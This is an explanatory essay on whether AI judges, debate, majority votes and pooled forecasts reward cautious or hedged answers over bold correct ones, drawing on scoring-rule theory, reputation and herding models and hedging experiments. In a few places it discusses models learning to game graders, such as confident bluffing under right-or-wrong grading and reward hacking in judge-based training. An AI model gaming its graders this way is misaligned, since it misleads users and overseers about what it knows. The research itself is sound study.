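# Do AI judges and votes among models favour cautious claims over bold ones that are right?

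## The question, and the ways AI systems are judged

Language models now do much of the grading of other language models' work. A developer who wants to know whether a new chatbot answers better than the old one can ask a third model to compare the two, thousands of times and at little cost. This is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the practice, found that GPT-4's choices agreed with those of human raters more than 80 per cent of the time. Models also decide debates between other models, vote on answers and pool their forecasts. Developers use many of these verdicts as rewards in training, so a bias in the judging can carry over into the models being trained. One suspected bias is towards caution. Judges may prefer an answer that hedges,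 stays general or keeps close to common opinion over a bold answer that is right, though there are also reasons to suspect the reverse.

Averaged over time, the closest planet to Earth is Mercury, although most sources say it is Venus. *Venus is not Earth's closest neighbor* (Stockman, Monroe and Cordner, 2019) calculates an average distance of 1.04 astronomical units for Mercury and 1.14 for Venus (one unit is the distance from Earth to the Sun). Venus comes nearer than any other planet, to about 0.28 units, but it is just as often on the far side of the Sun, 1.72 units away. The websites that list Venus had in effect counted only the close approaches.

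Suppose three models answer. The first replies "Mercury", the second replies "I think it's Mercury", and the third replies "It's one of the other planets in the solar system". All three are right, and a judge has to rank them.

### Three kinds of caution

Adding "I think" to a reply doesn't change its claim. According to the philosophical essay *Hedged testimony*, it changes how strongly the speaker commits to that claim. Such hedged wording has no effect on whether the claim is true. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gives an example with two answers to a question asking for the first prime number above 50. One opens with "I'm not sure" and correctly gives 53, while the other gives 51 "with a high degree of certainty", although 51 is 3 times 17. Hedges are also imprecise. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their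 Confidence*, point out that "probably March 10, 1879", offered as Einstein's birth date, leaves the reader unsure whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt.

The reply about "one of the other planets" is different because its content is vague. It claims so little that nothing could show it to be false. One of Ellinger and Groh's examples identifies the author of *The Golden Gate* with decreasing precision, as Alistair MacLean, a Scottish novelist, or a novelist. In longer answers, vagueness often means making many broad claims instead of a few definite ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an answer saying that exercise "reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk" with one saying that it "supports health, and enhances well-being".

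A vague answer is sometimes the best one. If a model's guesses at Einstein's birthday disagree about the day but agree on 1879, its best answer is "1879". *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) found that rewriting uncertain claims in less specific terms made more of them true, a clear trade-off between specificity and accuracy. But if a grader scores only truth, a true answer as vague as "one of the other planets" gets full marks. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) therefore scores informativeness separately from accuracy, and gives exponentially less credit for each coarser level of answer.

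Ellinger and Groh go a step further and put a price on error. A wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0. A correct answer scores according to how far it narrows the field. If there were N equally likely candidates and the answer leaves n of them open, the score is

log(N/n) / log(N).

They built the rule for dates and places, but it also works for planets. "One of the other planets" leaves all seven candidates open and scores 0, "Mercury or Venus" scores 0.64, "Mercury" scores 1 and "Venus" scores −1. If a model puts probability p on Mercury and the rest on Venus, its expected score for answering "Mercury" is 2p − 1, which exceeds 0.64 only when p is above about 82 per cent. Below that, the vaguer answer is the better policy. So some caution is correct, and how much depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

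The third kind of caution is taking a moderate position, meaning one close to the middle of the range, to what the judge already believed, or to what most others say. "Venus" is a moderate answer, although it is specific, unhedged and wrong. "I think it's Mercury" is hedged in wording but bold in position. The distinction is easier to see with probabilities, where 55 per cent for Mercury is a moderate forecast and 97 per cent is a bold one. We can infer little about two of these kinds of caution from evidence about the other, because a judge may mark down "I think" and still give platitudes high scores.

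A bold claim counts as correct boldness when the evidence available at the time supported it. A lucky guess at Mercury deserves no special credit, but anyone could have calculated the answer from the geometry of the orbits.

### How the judging works

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score, compare or choose among answers. In pointwise judging, it scores one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it compares two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows quickly (ten answers make 45), while single scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) ran every comparison twice with the sides swapped.

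A bigger difference is whether the judge has a reference answer, meaning a known correct solution to compare with. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models a judge without one. On a question with a single right answer, such a judge can rely only on its own ability to solve the problem, so it is in effect answering the question itself. If it believes the nearest planet is Venus, it will mark "Mercury" wrong, even if it has no bias against bold answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that on questions with one correct answer, a judge with the reference reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919, against 0.645 for a judge with neither the reference nor any background text. (Balanced accuracy averages the judge's success on right answers and on wrong ones, so random guessing scores 0.5.) Part of that gain comes from matching text, since a correct answer repeats the reference. When the task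 was to check sentences against an article, where many outputs are acceptable, a judge with only a reference scored 0.552, against 0.565 for one with neither aid. References help when there is one right answer, but many of the questions on which boldness matters don't have one.

Developers can train models directly on a judge's verdicts. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a judge score each answer from 0 to 9 and used its expected score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more frequent. Some developers give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria, and the rubric score then serves as the reward, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) notes that pairwise verdicts can be used directly in preference training. This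 training makes the winning answer more likely and the losing answer less likely.

A reward model does a similar job, but developers train it on many pairs of answers, each with the better one marked, until it can score any single answer. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability of winning. A gap of 0 means an even chance, and a gap of 1 means the higher-scoring answer should win about 73 per cent of the time. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score higher. The reward model's weights contain whatever patterns it learned from the preference data, including any bias towards caution or confidence, and nobody can correct these by rewriting its instructions because it has none.

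In debate, two AI systems take opposite sides of a question and try to persuade a judge, who rules for one of them. The judge may be a person or a model weaker than the debaters, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tests both. In a common variant, one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. The natural comparison is consultancy, in which the judge hears one advocate and no critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) turned debate verdicts into rewards by asking the judge eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the model that proposed the answer, that model received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

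Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, warn against confusing debate before a judge with another practice also called debate, in which several models discuss a question and then take a majority vote, with no judge. A vote can also run over many samples from one model. *TTVS* (2026) uses such a vote as a reward: the most frequent answer stands in for the truth, so samples that match it get 1 and the rest get 0. If twelve samples out of twenty answer "Venus", the eight that answer "Mercury" get nothing. Hedging makes no difference in such a scheme, because a program extracts only the final answer and counts "I think it's Mercury" as a vote for Mercury.

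A pooled forecast combines several probabilities into one, most simply by averaging, so 90, 60 and 60 per cent become 70. Statisticians sometimes then move the result further from 50 per cent, which they call extremizing. Developers use a pool as a reward when they train a forecasting model towards a market price instead of the actual outcome, since the price is roughly a pool of many traders' opinions. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes this as trading variance for bias. A price is less noisy than a single outcome, but the model also learns the traders' mistakes.

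### Calibration and the Brier score

Boldness can be measured exactly only in forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability p happen about a fraction p of the time. For example, it should rain on roughly 70 of the 100 days with a 70 per cent forecast. To check this, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) sorts forecasts into bins by probability and plots how often the events in each bin occurred. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who gives 50 per cent every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

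The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. Suppose an event's true probability is 0.8. A forecaster who reports 0.8 will score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not, so the expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 0.5 gives 0.25 whatever happens. Reporting either 0.6 or 1.0 gives an expected score of 0.20.

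That last tie arises because the expected score is always p(1 − p) plus the squared distance between the report and the true probability p, so erring towards the middle worsens the score exactly as much as erring by the same amount towards certainty. A scoring rule is called proper if honesty gives the best expected score, and some natural-looking rules are not proper. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that if the penalty is the plain distance from the outcome, without squaring, the best strategy is to report 0 or 1 whatever one believes, which rewards overconfidence. The Brier score favours neither caution nor overconfidence, so it is a good standard for checking judges that might. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) also used the negative Brier score as the reward for training a forecasting model.

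### Why a bold claim that came true proves little

Cases in which a judge rejected a bold claim that later proved right don't by themselves show that the judge was too timid, because many bold claims are wrong. Suppose 100 answers contradict the textbook and ten of them are correct. A judge that can't tell which ten will do well to reject all 100. It will be right 90 times, but anyone who looks only at the ten correct answers will see only its errors.

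Forecasting researchers know that judging forecasts only after extreme outcomes can favour people who always predict extremes. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a perfect forecaster, who knows everything knowable about the outcome, and an "extremist", who has the same knowledge but always adds 2.5 to the forecast. Outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over the largest 5 per cent of outcomes, the perfect forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the extremist's was only 1.16.

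Real forecasters show the same pattern. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters to argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reported that the forecasters in the survey who were closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. Contrarians with one or two spectacular successes were regarded as sages, though they were wrong more often than not. This happens because extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them.

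One fair way to test a judge is to count every bold claim, including the failures. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast and never by the outcome, which means taking all the claims made with 90 per cent confidence and checking how many came true. The other way is to fix the evidence or the content in advance, for instance by writing the same correct answer with and without hedging and checking whether the score changes.

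The second design matters most for hedged wording, because in ordinary use hedges carry some information about whether an answer is right. Among the answers that *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined, 64.0 per cent of those with a hedge were wrong, compared with 40.2 per cent of those without one. It may therefore be reasonable for a judge that cannot check the facts to give hedged answers lower marks, though the evidence from hedging is weak, since three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. A judge with a reference answer has no such reason to lower the correctness score of "I think it's Mercury" because of the hedge.

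### Two opposing hypotheses

One hypothesis is that judges reward caution because cautious claims are easy to defend. A judge that looks for faults will find few in a claim that commits to little, or in one that matches what it already believes, so both may score higher than they should. Bharadwaj and colleagues conjecture that vague statements drew fewer penalties in the data used to train reward models because they are harder to falsify. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) proposes a method for making poorly supported claims less specific, but warns that it could make weak systems look trustworthy "through vagueness alone".

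The rival hypothesis is that judges reward confidence because it looks like competence, a pattern familiar from human audiences. The column *clear confident and wrong* compares a pundit who tells a simple, certain story with an economist who lists three risks on each side, and calls the pundit compelling and the economist boring. Language models learn from human writing and preferences, so they may well have picked up the same taste. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports that judges mark down uncertain wording. On this view, judges prefer "Mercury" to "I think it's Mercury", and may prefer a confident but wrong "Venus" to both.

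The two hypotheses contradict each other only if caution is a single trait. On the same question, a judge could mark an answer down for saying "I think", accept the platitude, and prefer "Venus" to "Mercury".

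## What theory predicts about judges who cannot check a claim

A judge can disadvantage bold claims without making a mistake. Suppose a judge cannot look up the answer to a question and has only an argument to go on. Before it hears the argument, its prior belief is 5 per cent in a bold claim and 60 per cent in a moderate one. A writer argues for each claim on its own, and the two arguments are equally strong, meaning that each is four times as likely to appear if its claim is true as if it is false.

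Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, and here it means multiplying the odds by four. The odds on the bold claim rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of 4/23, or about 17 per cent. The odds on the moderate claim rise from 3:2 to 12:2, a probability of about 86 per cent.

The judge has made no error. If its beliefs are calibrated, about 17 of every 100 bold claims that reach it with such an argument are true. But if the writer's reward is the judge's final belief, the writer gets 0.17 for arguing for the bold claim and 0.86 for arguing for the moderate one. This is so even if the writer is certain that the bold claim is true and the moderate one false, perhaps because of evidence the judge cannot assess. To get 0.86 for the bold claim, the writer would need an argument that is 114 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false.

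Rewarding the change in the judge's belief doesn't solve the problem, because the bold claim gained 12 points and the moderate one gained 26. But four independent arguments, each as strong as the first, would raise the judge's belief in the bold claim to 93 per cent. So a judge of this kind can accept a bold claim, but only if the case for it can be divided into parts that the judge can weigh.

That example concerns moderate positions, but a simpler argument from logic covers vague claims. If one claim entails another, the second is at least as probable as the first, because it is true whenever the first is. "Mercury" entails "Mercury or Venus", which entails "one of the other planets". A judge who gives Mercury 10 per cent and Venus 88 per cent must give "Mercury or Venus" 98 per cent and "one of the other planets" 100 per cent. A writer rewarded according to the judge's belief therefore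 does best with the vaguest claim. Even an expert judge never ranks the specific claim as more probable, but vagueness gains the writer less. If the expert is 99 per cent sure of Mercury, a vaguer claim can gain only one percentage point, compared with 90 from the ignorant judge. Ellinger and Groh's scoring rule counters this advantage.

Neither argument applies to hedged wording, which matters to a rational judge only as a clue to how much the writer knows.

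### When the judge is rating the writer

Judges often use a claim to decide how good its author is. Economists have modelled this situation for managers, employees, forecasters and newspapers who want to look well informed. Most of the models predict some form of caution, though for different reasons.

In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that some news outlets always learn the truth and others get only a noisy signal of it. Readers cannot tell which are which. They want accurate news, but a report that contradicts their expectations makes them suspect that the outlet is one of the less accurate ones. Suppose readers believe that half of all outlets are always right and the other half are right 70 per cent of the time, and that every outlet reports honestly. If an outlet reports that a claim is true when readers gave it only a 5 per cent chance, the probability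 they assign to that outlet always being right falls from 50 per cent to 14 per cent. If it reports that the claim is false, that probability rises to 58 per cent.

Gentzkow and Shapiro conclude that outlets will slant their reports towards what readers already believe, but less so when readers are likely to learn the truth later. In the example, an outlet that reports the unlikely claim and turns out to be right ends up at 59 per cent, while one that denies it and turns out to be wrong ends up at zero. An outlet that is certain of the claim and cares only about its reputation should report it only when readers have more than about a 43 per cent chance of finding out the truth. For many of the questions that developers give to an LLM judge, nobody ever learns the correct answer.

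An employee whose pay depends on a boss's opinion has a similar problem. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that subjective evaluation gives workers a reason to conform to their supervisor's view. In the basic model, as described in the Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men*, a boss wants an employee to work hard at estimating some number, and the boss has a rougher estimate of it. If nobody will ever learn more about the number than these two estimates provide, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

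This reward is harmless as long as the employee knows nothing about the boss's opinion. If the boss's estimate is the truth plus random noise, the employee's best guess at it is the same as their best guess at the truth. Suppose that guess is 100. The employee does best to report 100 honestly, unless they overhear the boss say "60", in which case they do best to report 60. A vaguer hint would move their report part of the way towards 60. Prendergast found that firms may do better to give up incentive pay altogether to keep their workers honest.

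An LLM judge without a reference answer is in much the same position as the boss, since it has to compare each answer with its own attempt at the question. The model it grades may well have learned from similar text, and would then be able to predict the judge's attempt fairly well.

The problem can persist even when the writer and the judge want nearly the same thing. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows the merits of several projects and shares the decision maker's preferences among them but, unlike the decision maker, sees no value in choosing none of them. When choosing none is moderately attractive to the decision maker, the adviser leans towards projects that look better, even when both would gain more from another one, because a recommendation is useless to the adviser if the decision maker rejects it.

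Other people's choices can have the same effect as a boss's opinion. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers and ignore substantial private information. In their model, two managers, each with a good or bad private signal about an investment, decide in turn whether to make it. "Smart" managers get informative signals and "dumb" ones get noise, but neither manager knows which type they are. The labour market then sees both decisions and the result. Scharfstein and Stein also assumed that smart managers' signals tend to agree, even when they are wrong. Disagreeing therefore makes the managers look dumb, but if they fail together they may only have been unlucky, so the second manager follows the first.

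Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this assumption of correlated signals is unnecessary except in a special case. Suppose there are equal numbers of smart managers, whose signals are right 80 per cent of the time, and dumb managers, whose signals are right 50 per cent of the time. The investment initially has a 60 per cent chance of success. The first manager gets a good signal and invests, which raises the estimated chance to 74 per cent. The second gets a bad signal, which brings it back to 60 per cent. Success is still more likely than failure, so the second manager would rather look like someone who had seen a good signal. If the market assumes that managers follow their own signals, it will on average put the chance that the second manager is smart at 48 per cent after investing and 42 per cent after declining.

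The investment may still be a bad one. If success earns 1 and failure loses 2, its expected value at a 60 per cent chance of success is −0.2. An investor using their own money would decline. Such investors sometimes copy each other, reasonably, because earlier decisions carry information. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this statistical herding. The manager in the example had already taken the first manager's decision into account, and invested only for reputation. An observer cannot easily tell the two kinds of herding apart, and the same problem arises when language models change their votes after seeing each other's.

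### Forecasters who want to look well informed

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) contains the reputation model closest to ordinary forecasting. Everyone begins with the same prior expectation, and each forecaster then receives a private signal. More talented forecasters get more accurate signals, but nobody knows their own talent. The market compares each forecast with what happened and estimates how accurate the forecaster's signal was.

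Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2 per cent, and a forecaster's own research, taken alone, points to 6 per cent. If the research is as reliable as the common expectation, the honest forecast is halfway between them, at 4 per cent. People who take forecasts at face value will infer from a forecast of 4 that the research pointed to 6. But the forecaster expects growth of 4 per cent, so research that pointed to 4 would probably look better than research that pointed to 6. The forecaster can create that impression by announcing 3. In general, if an honest forecast gives the research a weight of w, the shaded forecast gives it a weight of w², so here the weight falls from a half to a quarter.

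This trick works only if the market takes forecasts at face value. A market that expects shading can correct for it, which gives forecasters a reason to change their forecasts again. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no stable outcome exists in which forecasters reveal everything they know. Coarser reports can be stable, such as saying only whether growth will be "high" or "low". If the standard deviation of the prior is two percentage points, the market should read "high" as a forecast of about 3.1 per cent, whether the forecaster's research pointed to 2.5 or to 6. These reports are not biased towards the middle, but they leave out most of what the forecaster knows. The model therefore predicts that claims will be moderate when the judge is naive and vague when the judge expects shading.

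Two changes to the assumptions remove the caution. If forecasters know how talented they are, the talented ones have more reason to depart from the common expectation. Bold forecasts then become a sign of talent, so forecasters exaggerate. If the market instead commits beforehand to scoring forecasts by the size of their errors, forecasters do best by reporting what they honestly expect.

Data on real forecasters also give the caution theory only limited support. If forecasters shade their forecasts toward the common expectation, high forecasts should tend to turn out too low. The studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite found a strong tendency for high forecasts to turn out too high, which fits exaggeration. A laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, *Looking into Crystal Balls*, did confirm one part of the reputation theory, that people report more truthfully when the outcome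 is more uncertain and the common expectation is therefore weaker. But some of the subjects' behaviour did not fit the standard theory.

### Contests reward exaggeration

If only the best forecaster gets a prize, forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate how far their views differ from the common expectation instead. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) treats reputation and contests within a single framework, and the growth example works for both. Suppose a very large number of forecasters compete, and those who are exactly right share the prize. Most forecasts lie near the common expectation of 2 per cent, so a winner there would share with many others. A forecaster whose honest forecast is 4 per cent can go slightly higher and barely lower the chance of being right, while noticeably reducing the number of people to share with.

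When all the forecasters reason this way, each gives their private research a weight of 0.62 instead of 0.5 in this example, according to Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula. The forecast becomes about 4.5 per cent, compared with 4 from an honest forecaster and 3 from one protecting a reputation. An observer who knows the rules of the contest can at least reverse the exaggeration and recover the forecaster's information, which isn't possible with a coarse report of "high".

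The effect is stronger for probabilities. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled two forecasters who care about both their own score under a proper scoring rule and beating each other. They found that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe.

In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), two forecasters believe that an event has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20 per cent chance. By reporting a number above 0.9, the first forecaster would win if the event happens, and so would expect an 80 per cent chance of winning. With a single event,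 the highest report wins if the event happens and the lowest wins if it doesn't, so a forecaster whose report falls between two rivals' never wins, however accurate the forecast.

Contestants do act on such incentives. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball games. He modelled both the games and the forecasts that other contestants were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

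Contests of this kind are hard to fix. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the winner depends only on the forecasts and outcomes, without chance, no rule can always make honesty strictly the best policy. They therefore propose a lottery in which a better score improves a forecaster's chance of winning. With two forecasters, that chance is one half plus half the difference between their own score and the other's, where a score is 1 minus the squared error. Suppose one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.9 and the other reports 0.6. The first expects to win with probability 0.545 by reporting 0.9, and 0.540 by reporting 1.0.

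Forecasters now do best by reporting honestly, but the better forecaster wins only slightly more than half the time. Running a separate lottery for each of many events, and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, raises the chance of selecting the best forecaster close to 1. Honesty remains the best strategy in this version only if the forecasters believe that the events are independent, meaning that learning how one turned out would not change their forecasts of the others.

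These results all require that outcomes decide who wins. If a judge who cannot check the claims picks the winner, competition rewards the claim the judge finds most believable. In the rational-judge example, the bold claim at 17 per cent would lose every comparison with the moderate claim at 86 per cent. Pairwise judging can therefore penalise boldness more than pointwise judging does, because the bold writer would get nothing from the comparison instead of a score of 0.17.

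### Right-or-wrong grading rewards the flat guess

Many tests of language models give 1 mark for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, with no contest or reputation involved. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such grading helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. "I don't know" always scores 0, and any guess with some chance of being right has an expected score above 0, so abstaining is never the best policy. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

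When a benchmark gives no credit for "I don't know", a model that always guesses will outscore one that has the same knowledge but admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no such credit. The exception was WildBench, on which a language model grades answers from 1 to 10 using a rubric. Under that rubric, "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

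Vague answers may also lose marks. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". A grader who expects a date will probably give the vaguer answer no marks, even if it is true. Their formal result covers abstaining but not hedged wording, which loses no marks if the grader checks only the final answer.

Right-or-wrong grading favours specific, unhedged answers, but it does not reward bold positions. A model scores best by giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, and that is often the conventional one. A model that gives Venus 60 per cent and Mercury 40 per cent should answer "Venus" every time. Over 100 such questions, it would never give the less probable answer, although that answer would be right about 40 times.

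The obvious fix is to penalise wrong answers, as Ellinger and Groh's rule does. Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p exceeds t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is 80 per cent sure should abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) used a related idea in training and found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

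Kalai and colleagues argue that stating the threshold matters more than getting it exactly right, because a model can adapt to a stated threshold. Without a stated penalty, the test cannot show whether a cautious model or a bold one is better, because each may be best under some penalty.

The argument also assumes that the grader knows the answer. If the grader is an LLM judge without a reference answer, a model gains most by stating the judge's own opinion without hedging, which combines confident wording with a conventional position.

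### One belief, four rewards

Suppose a writer believes an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening, while the writer's peers say 60 per cent. The best report depends on the reward. Under the Brier score it is 0.9, with an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Reporting the peers' 0.6 doubles the expected penalty to 0.18.

Reciprocal scoring, which organisers can use when no outcome is available, rewards a report for being close to the peers' median. If that median is 0.6, the best report is 0.6 whatever the writer believes. If the penalty is instead the squared distance from the outcome plus the squared distance from the peers' median, the best report for a writer who believes 0.9 is 0.75, halfway between the belief and the median. Even a modest weight on agreement would move the report part of the way toward the median.

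Under a winner-take-all prize, the best number to report depends on what peers report. If every peer reports exactly 60 per cent, any higher number wins whenever the event happens, so a writer whose honest estimate is above 60 per cent gains nothing by exaggerating. But peers usually differ. If 60 per cent is only their median and a few may report more than 90 per cent, the writer should report a higher number than any of them. If a yes-or-no answer is graded right or wrong, the writer should say "yes", and so should a writer who thinks the event is only 51 per cent likely.

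| Reward | Best report for a writer who believes 90% | How other reports compare |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.9 | Expected cost is 0.09 for 0.9, 0.10 for 1.0 and 0.18 for 0.6 |
| Closeness to the peers' median | 0.6 | 0.9 misses the median by 0.3, whether or not the event happens |
| Winner-take-all prize | Any number above every rival's, so close to 1.0 if some rivals may exceed 0.9 | 0.9 wins nine times in ten if it is the highest report, and never if it lies between two rivals |
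| Right-or-wrong grading | "Yes", with no probability | "Yes" has an expected score of 0.9, "no" 0.1 and "I don't know" 0 |

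## Experiments on wording: how judges treat "I think" and "probably"

Several experiments have shown judges the same answers with and without a hedge, which tests the effect of wording but not of vague or moderate answers. Most found that judges treat an answer less favourably when it is hedged. The reduction ranges from nothing to about half of a judge's favourable verdicts, depending on the judge, the phrase and whether the judge scores one answer or compares two.

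### The EMBER benchmark

The fullest test of LLM judges is EMBER, a benchmark introduced in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* Its first part has 2,000 short factual questions, each with a reference answer and a reply from GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot. GPT-4o wrote two more versions of every reply, one with a strengthener, such as "I am confident", and one with a hedge, such as "I'm not sure". People checked that the new versions read naturally. The judge was given the question, the reference answer and one version of the reply, and marked the reply as correct or incorrect.

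The second part has 823 instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. The judge had to pick the correct response without a reference answer. The researchers added hedges and strengtheners in every combination and showed the judge each pair in both orders.

They tested five judges, all of them models from 2024 or earlier. The table gives the results for GPT-4's correct replies and for the pairs, in per cent.

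| Judge | Correct replies accepted: plain | With a strengthener | With a hedge | Right response chosen: both plain | Only the right one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 |

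All five judges accepted fewer correct replies when the replies were hedged. The paper mistakenly describes GPT-4-turbo as an exception that accepted slightly more. Its main table swaps this judge's figures for correct and incorrect replies, and combining the separate results for the two question collections shows that its acceptance rate for correct replies fell from 91.7 to 88.5 per cent.

The judges also accepted fewer incorrect replies when the replies were hedged. GPT-4o rejected 88.6 per cent of GPT-4's wrong replies with hedges and 82.1 per cent without, while Llama-3-8B rejected 87.2 per cent with hedges and 46.8 per cent without. The hedges therefore made the judges stricter on both correct and incorrect replies. This lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy, because it lost 19 percentage points on the correct replies and gained only 6.5 on the incorrect ones, and there were more than five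 times as many correct replies.

Adding a strengthener to only the right response in a pair also made every judge less likely to choose it, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3 to 90.9 per cent. The judges favoured plain statements most, emphatic ones less and hedged ones least. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that judges reward displays of confidence. They seem to prefer answers without any comment on how reliable the answer is.

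The wording hardly affected human judges. Nine annotators, in three groups of three, judged 100 of the replies with access to the reference answers, and each group saw one version. Their accuracy was 87.3 per cent for plain replies, 87.3 for strengthened ones and 87.0 for hedged ones. The sample is too small to rule out a penalty of a few points, but a fall as large as GPT-4o's would have shown up.

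EMBER may exaggerate the penalty for ordinary hedging because of the phrases it tests. They are the 20 hedges that language models used most often in an earlier study, and neither "I think" nor "probably" is among them. Several are much stronger: "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and "I don't know" sound like refusals to answer, and "seems unlikely" can sound like a denial of the claim it accompanies. These three make up 21 per cent of the hedges, so a judge that rejected only the replies containing them would show a fall about as large as GPT-4o's. But they can't account for Llama-3-8B's loss of 47 points, and the human annotators coped with them.

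The researchers also tested hedges in a more realistic comparison. Llama-3-70B compared responses by GPT-4o with responses by the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, and preferred GPT-4o's 58.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, it preferred them only 22.8 per cent of the time. Hedges had lowered the same judge's accuracy on GPT-4's correct replies by only 3 points when it scored them one at a time against a reference. In the comparison, both responses could be correct, or neither, so the judge often had little besides the hedges to separate them.

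### Hedging as a tie-breaker

*Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) later tested that situation directly, starting with a pilot of 80 items made from five questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). The judge accepted 95 per cent of correct answers when they were worded plainly and 60 per cent when they were hedged. If the pilot was balanced like the later benchmark, those rates represent 19 and 12 answers out of 20.

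Datta and Baitalik inspected the errors and found that some came from their own templates. Several of the hedged Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, and the judge could plausibly have misread them. They rewrote the templates in simpler language, added automatic checks and expanded the set to 320 questions and 5,120 items. The penalty then disappeared, with the judge accepting 99.84 per cent of the plain correct answers and 99.92 per cent of the hedged ones.

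The judge still showed a strong preference when it compared answers in pairs. It received the reference answer and two candidates, and had to choose the more correct candidate or declare a tie.

| The two answers | Plain answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged one correct, plain one incorrect | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

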